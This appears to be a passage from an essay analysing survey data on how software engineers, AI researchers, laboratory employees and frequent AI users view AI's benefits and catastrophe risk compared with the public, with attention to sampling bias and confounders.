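Engineers choose whether to answer these surveys, so the results have some of the same problems as forum posts. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow promotes its survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent visitors are more likely to see it. Only about a fifth of respondents in 2025 lived in the United States, so differences from American polls may reflect country as well as occupation.

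The survey could understate or overstate how favourable engineers are towards AI. In 2026, 64% of respondents said they visited Stack Overflow less for simple questions, as chatbots now answer many of them. The engineers most enthusiastic about AI may therefore have stopped visiting and never seen the survey. People who are sick of hearing about AI may have given up when they reached the questions about it. Of the 30,903 people who responded, only 14,428 answered the question about favourability. Of these, 8,949 were favourable, which is 62% of those who answered the question and 29% of everyone who took part.

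Another survey from the same summer shows how much results can depend on who volunteers and what they are asked. State of Devs 2026 collected 5,463 responses between 5 July and 5 September, and a French article, *« C'est une période incertaine pour les développeurs »* (2026), reports its results. Of the 4,866 people who described their feelings about AI, 50% were positive, 39% negative and 11% neutral. (The article puts the negative share at 42%, but the counts it lists add up to 39%.) Stack Overflow's respondents were 62% favourable and 22% unfavourable. Although the average response to State of Devs was slightly favourable, 314 people were completely negative and only 150 completely positive.

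JetBrains tries harder to correct for these problems. It weights its results by region, employment, programming language and use of its own products, but acknowledges in its *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025) that its customers may still have been more likely to respond. In its 2026 survey of 28,945 developers, 96% of those with jobs used at least one AI tool at work. If that is even roughly right, nearly all engineers now use AI, and non-users to compare them with are getting hard to find.

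### Fear of losing work

It is unclear whether engineers fear for their jobs more than other workers. TechRadar reports that 17% of developers in the 2026 Stack Overflow survey were concerned that AI might replace them. That is well below the 30% of employed Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI might make their jobs obsolete. But the result depends on the format of the question. If the developers chose from a list of concerns, for instance, many who would have said yes to a direct question may have chosen other concerns instead.

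In State of Devs, 26% of respondents thought they would likely have to change careers within five years for reasons beyond their control. This is close to the 27% of American workers who told Gallup they worried that technology could make their job obsolete, but "reasons beyond their control" also covers illness, a recession and a bankrupt employer.

The job market is bad. @IT's *「JavaScriptを抜いた」 10年かけて首位になった言語は？* (2026) reports that only 18% of developers told JetBrains their local job market was good. Yet three in four would choose the same career again, which suggests that the profession is not in despair.

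Adaptavist, a software company, surveyed 1,000 developers in the United States and four European countries and found a gloomier mood. ITPro's *‘Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology’* reports that nearly half thought AI was making software development a less attractive career, and that 44% of mid-career developers and 31% of those early in their careers would remove AI from the workplace if they could. The developers surveyed use AI heavily, and about eight in ten regularly deploy several agents for one task.

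Their reasons are mostly about skills and prospects. Sixty-three percent said AI had reduced how much they learned from hands-on coding, and seven in ten worried that junior developers relied on it too heavily. Backes makes a similar complaint. People outside the industry apparently see a threat too. Jain found that software engineering was one of only two industries where voters didn't oppose a ban on automation.

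None of these surveys seems to have asked engineers whether AI could destroy humanity, so nobody can say from a large sample whether engineers who use AI fear catastrophe more than the public does. The closest substitute is YouGov's wider group of technology workers.

### Researchers and laboratory employees

AI researchers understand AI far better than most engineers do, so they should be a fairer test of Graham's remark. They generally expect more good from AI than the public does. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* reports a 2024 Pew comparison in which 56% of AI experts and 17% of the public thought AI would have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years. The gap was wider on how people do their jobs, where 73% of experts and 23% of the public expected a positive effect.

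A person can expect AI to do a lot of good and still think there is a small chance that it will kill everyone. Researchers' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe was 5% in 2023, the same as in a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts. The American public's median was three times as high, though less reliable. On the available figures, researchers are less alarmed than the public about catastrophe and more hopeful about AI's other effects, which is the opposite of what Graham's remark suggests.

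But a minority of researchers are much more worried than the median respondent. In the 2022 survey the mean was 14%, nearly three times the median, because some researchers gave very high estimates. Depending on which researchers they mostly meet, people could sincerely conclude that the experts are terrified or that they aren't worried at all.

AI researchers are also a self-selected group. People who believe AI is harmful are less likely to spend ten years building it, and researchers who come to believe it may leave. This would make researchers look calmer than equally knowledgeable people outside the field. But some people become AI researchers to make AI safer, which would have the opposite effect. It isn't obvious which effect is larger, though AI safety is still a small part of the field.

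A more serious problem is that these surveys date from 2022 to 2024, before agents did much of the work that engineers now comment on, and long before the break-ins of July 2026. Graham's remark could be right about researchers today even if it was wrong in 2023. Repeating the old question would show whether their median answer has changed.

The evidence is weaker still for employees of AI laboratories. Some of them signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026. Because the signatories selected themselves, the letter is good evidence that concern about the pace of development exists inside the laboratories but poor evidence of how common it is. If 400 of a laboratory's 4,000 employees signed such a letter, the other 3,600 would include people who disagree with it, people who agree but worry about their careers, and people who were on holiday, so the share who agree could be 10% or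 70%.

A signature may still deserve more weight than a poll answer. Laboratory employees often own shares in their employer, so those who support slowing down risk their own money as well as their manager's goodwill. This counts against the idea that people who profit from AI can't be alarmed by it. Self-interest could also explain some signatures, since a slower pace might make it harder for smaller rivals to catch up with the leading laboratories, but this seems a better explanation for executives than for junior engineers.

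An anonymous survey of randomly sampled employees would show how common the concern is. The laboratories could easily allow one, but they have an obvious reason to dislike some possible results.

### People who use AI and people who don't

Engineers differ from the public in many ways besides how much they use AI, so polls of the general public allow a more direct comparison by AI use. In a June 2025 YouGov poll, 51% of weekly AI users expected AI to have good effects on society and 27% expected bad ones, compared with 26% and 47% of all adults. Weekly users made up 32% of the sample, so about 14% of everyone else must have expected good effects and about 56% bad ones.

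Users' hopes for AI don't seem to stop them worrying about it. Rutgers found in its latest survey that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults. Since daily users were 27% of the population, the figure for everyone else must have been about 51%. That 3-point gap could easily be due to chance.

In YouGov's poll of late 2024, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end humanity, compared with 36% of all adults, according to MarketingProfs. If one in ten of the poll's 1,110 respondents claimed to know a great deal, the margin of error for that group would be around 9 points, so the gap is probably real but could be much smaller than 13 points.

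| Survey | Group | Answer | Group's share | Everyone else (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, June 2025 | Weekly users | Effect on society positive | 51% | 14% |
| YouGov, June 2025 | Weekly users | Effect on society negative | 27% | 56% |
| Rutgers, August 2026 | Daily users | Worried about AI | 48% | 51% |
| MarketingProfs (YouGov), late 2024 | Say they know a great deal | Concerned about extinction | 49% | About 35%, if the group was a tenth of the sample |

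The three results are more consistent than they seem. People weigh the good against the bad when asked about AI's effect on society, and frequent users have seen more of the good. They can ignore the good when asked whether they are worried. People who are impressed by AI also have reason for both hope and fear, whereas someone who thinks chatbots are little more than autocomplete will expect little benefit from them and no catastrophe.

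The late 2024 result is the best evidence in Graham's favour, provided that people who say they understand AI actually do. Rutgers asked its respondents whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate. Of the daily users, 82% said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. But daily users got 49% of the answers right, and the average for everyone was 48%. Guessing would get about half right, so unless the survey counted many "don't know" answers as wrong, neither group showed any knowledge of AI.

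Claiming to know a great deal about AI and using it every day are therefore both poor signs of understanding it. The people who told YouGov they knew a great deal may include a few experts and many who had watched a lot of videos about AI, which could have made them both more confident and more afraid. To test Graham's remark properly, a pollster would have to ask the extinction question alongside a good knowledge test and compare the answers of people with high and low scores.

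### Why users are more hopeful

The gap between frequent users and everyone else may exist because people who like AI choose to use it, because using it makes people like it, or because both depend on something else, such as age or sex.

Many people clearly use AI because they like it. About half of American adults don't use chatbots, and The Next Web reports that 60% of those non-users told Pew they weren't interested, rather than citing a lack of access or skill. Someone who thinks AI is ruining the internet is unlikely to use it every day. AI users are self-selected, much as forum members are, but here the selection favours enthusiasts.

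If the second explanation is right, opinion of AI should improve as more people use it. If weekly use caused the whole 37-point gap in positive expectations, each 10-point rise in the share of weekly users would raise the national positive share by nearly 4 points. YouGov's positive share rose from 26% in June 2025 to 31% in April 2026, as one would expect if weekly use had grown by about 13 points. But confidence in AI stayed flat in Rutgers' surveys while the share who had tried it rose from 50% to 72%, and among engineers, favourable views fell while use rose sharply. Bad news about AI may have cancelled out a real effect of use, or the newest users may be people who never wanted to use it.

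In the 2026 Stack Overflow survey, 71% of engineers who use AI daily were favourable towards it, compared with 62% of all engineers. If about half of the respondents were daily users, as the figures for coding tools suggest, about 53% of the others were favourable, so even engineers who use AI less often seem to like it on balance. The difference between the groups doesn't separate the first two explanations, since engineers who like a tool tend to use it more.

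Age and sex can't account for most of the gap in expectations. Men use AI more than women, and in June 2025, 19% of men and 7% of women had used it to help with coding. Suppose that 60% of weekly users were men, compared with 45% of everyone else, and that men were 20 points more likely than women to expect a positive effect. Sex would then explain only 3 of the gap's 37 points (15% of 20). Age probably narrows the gap, because young adults use AI a lot but have become more negative about it than older adults.

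Age could matter much more for fear of extinction. In April 2023, concern was 30 points higher among under-30s than among people aged 65 and over. If young people made up 40% of those who claimed to know a great deal about AI, and 20% of all adults, an age gap of that size would account for about 6 of the 13 points between the two groups. These proportions are guesses, and the age gap seems to have closed by 2026, but up to half of the apparent effect of knowledge could come from youth.

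Studying workers who have to use AI would help to separate the effect of using it from the effect of already liking it. Nearly a third of employed Americans told Rutgers that their job requires them to use AI, so not all of them started because they liked it. A researcher could find a company that introduces AI tools in one office a year before the others, and ask staff in every office about AI's effect on society, their own jobs and human extinction, before the tools arrive and a year later. If views in the first office changed more than in the others, using the tools would be the likely cause. It may be too late to run this study on engineers, because so few are still waiting for the tools.
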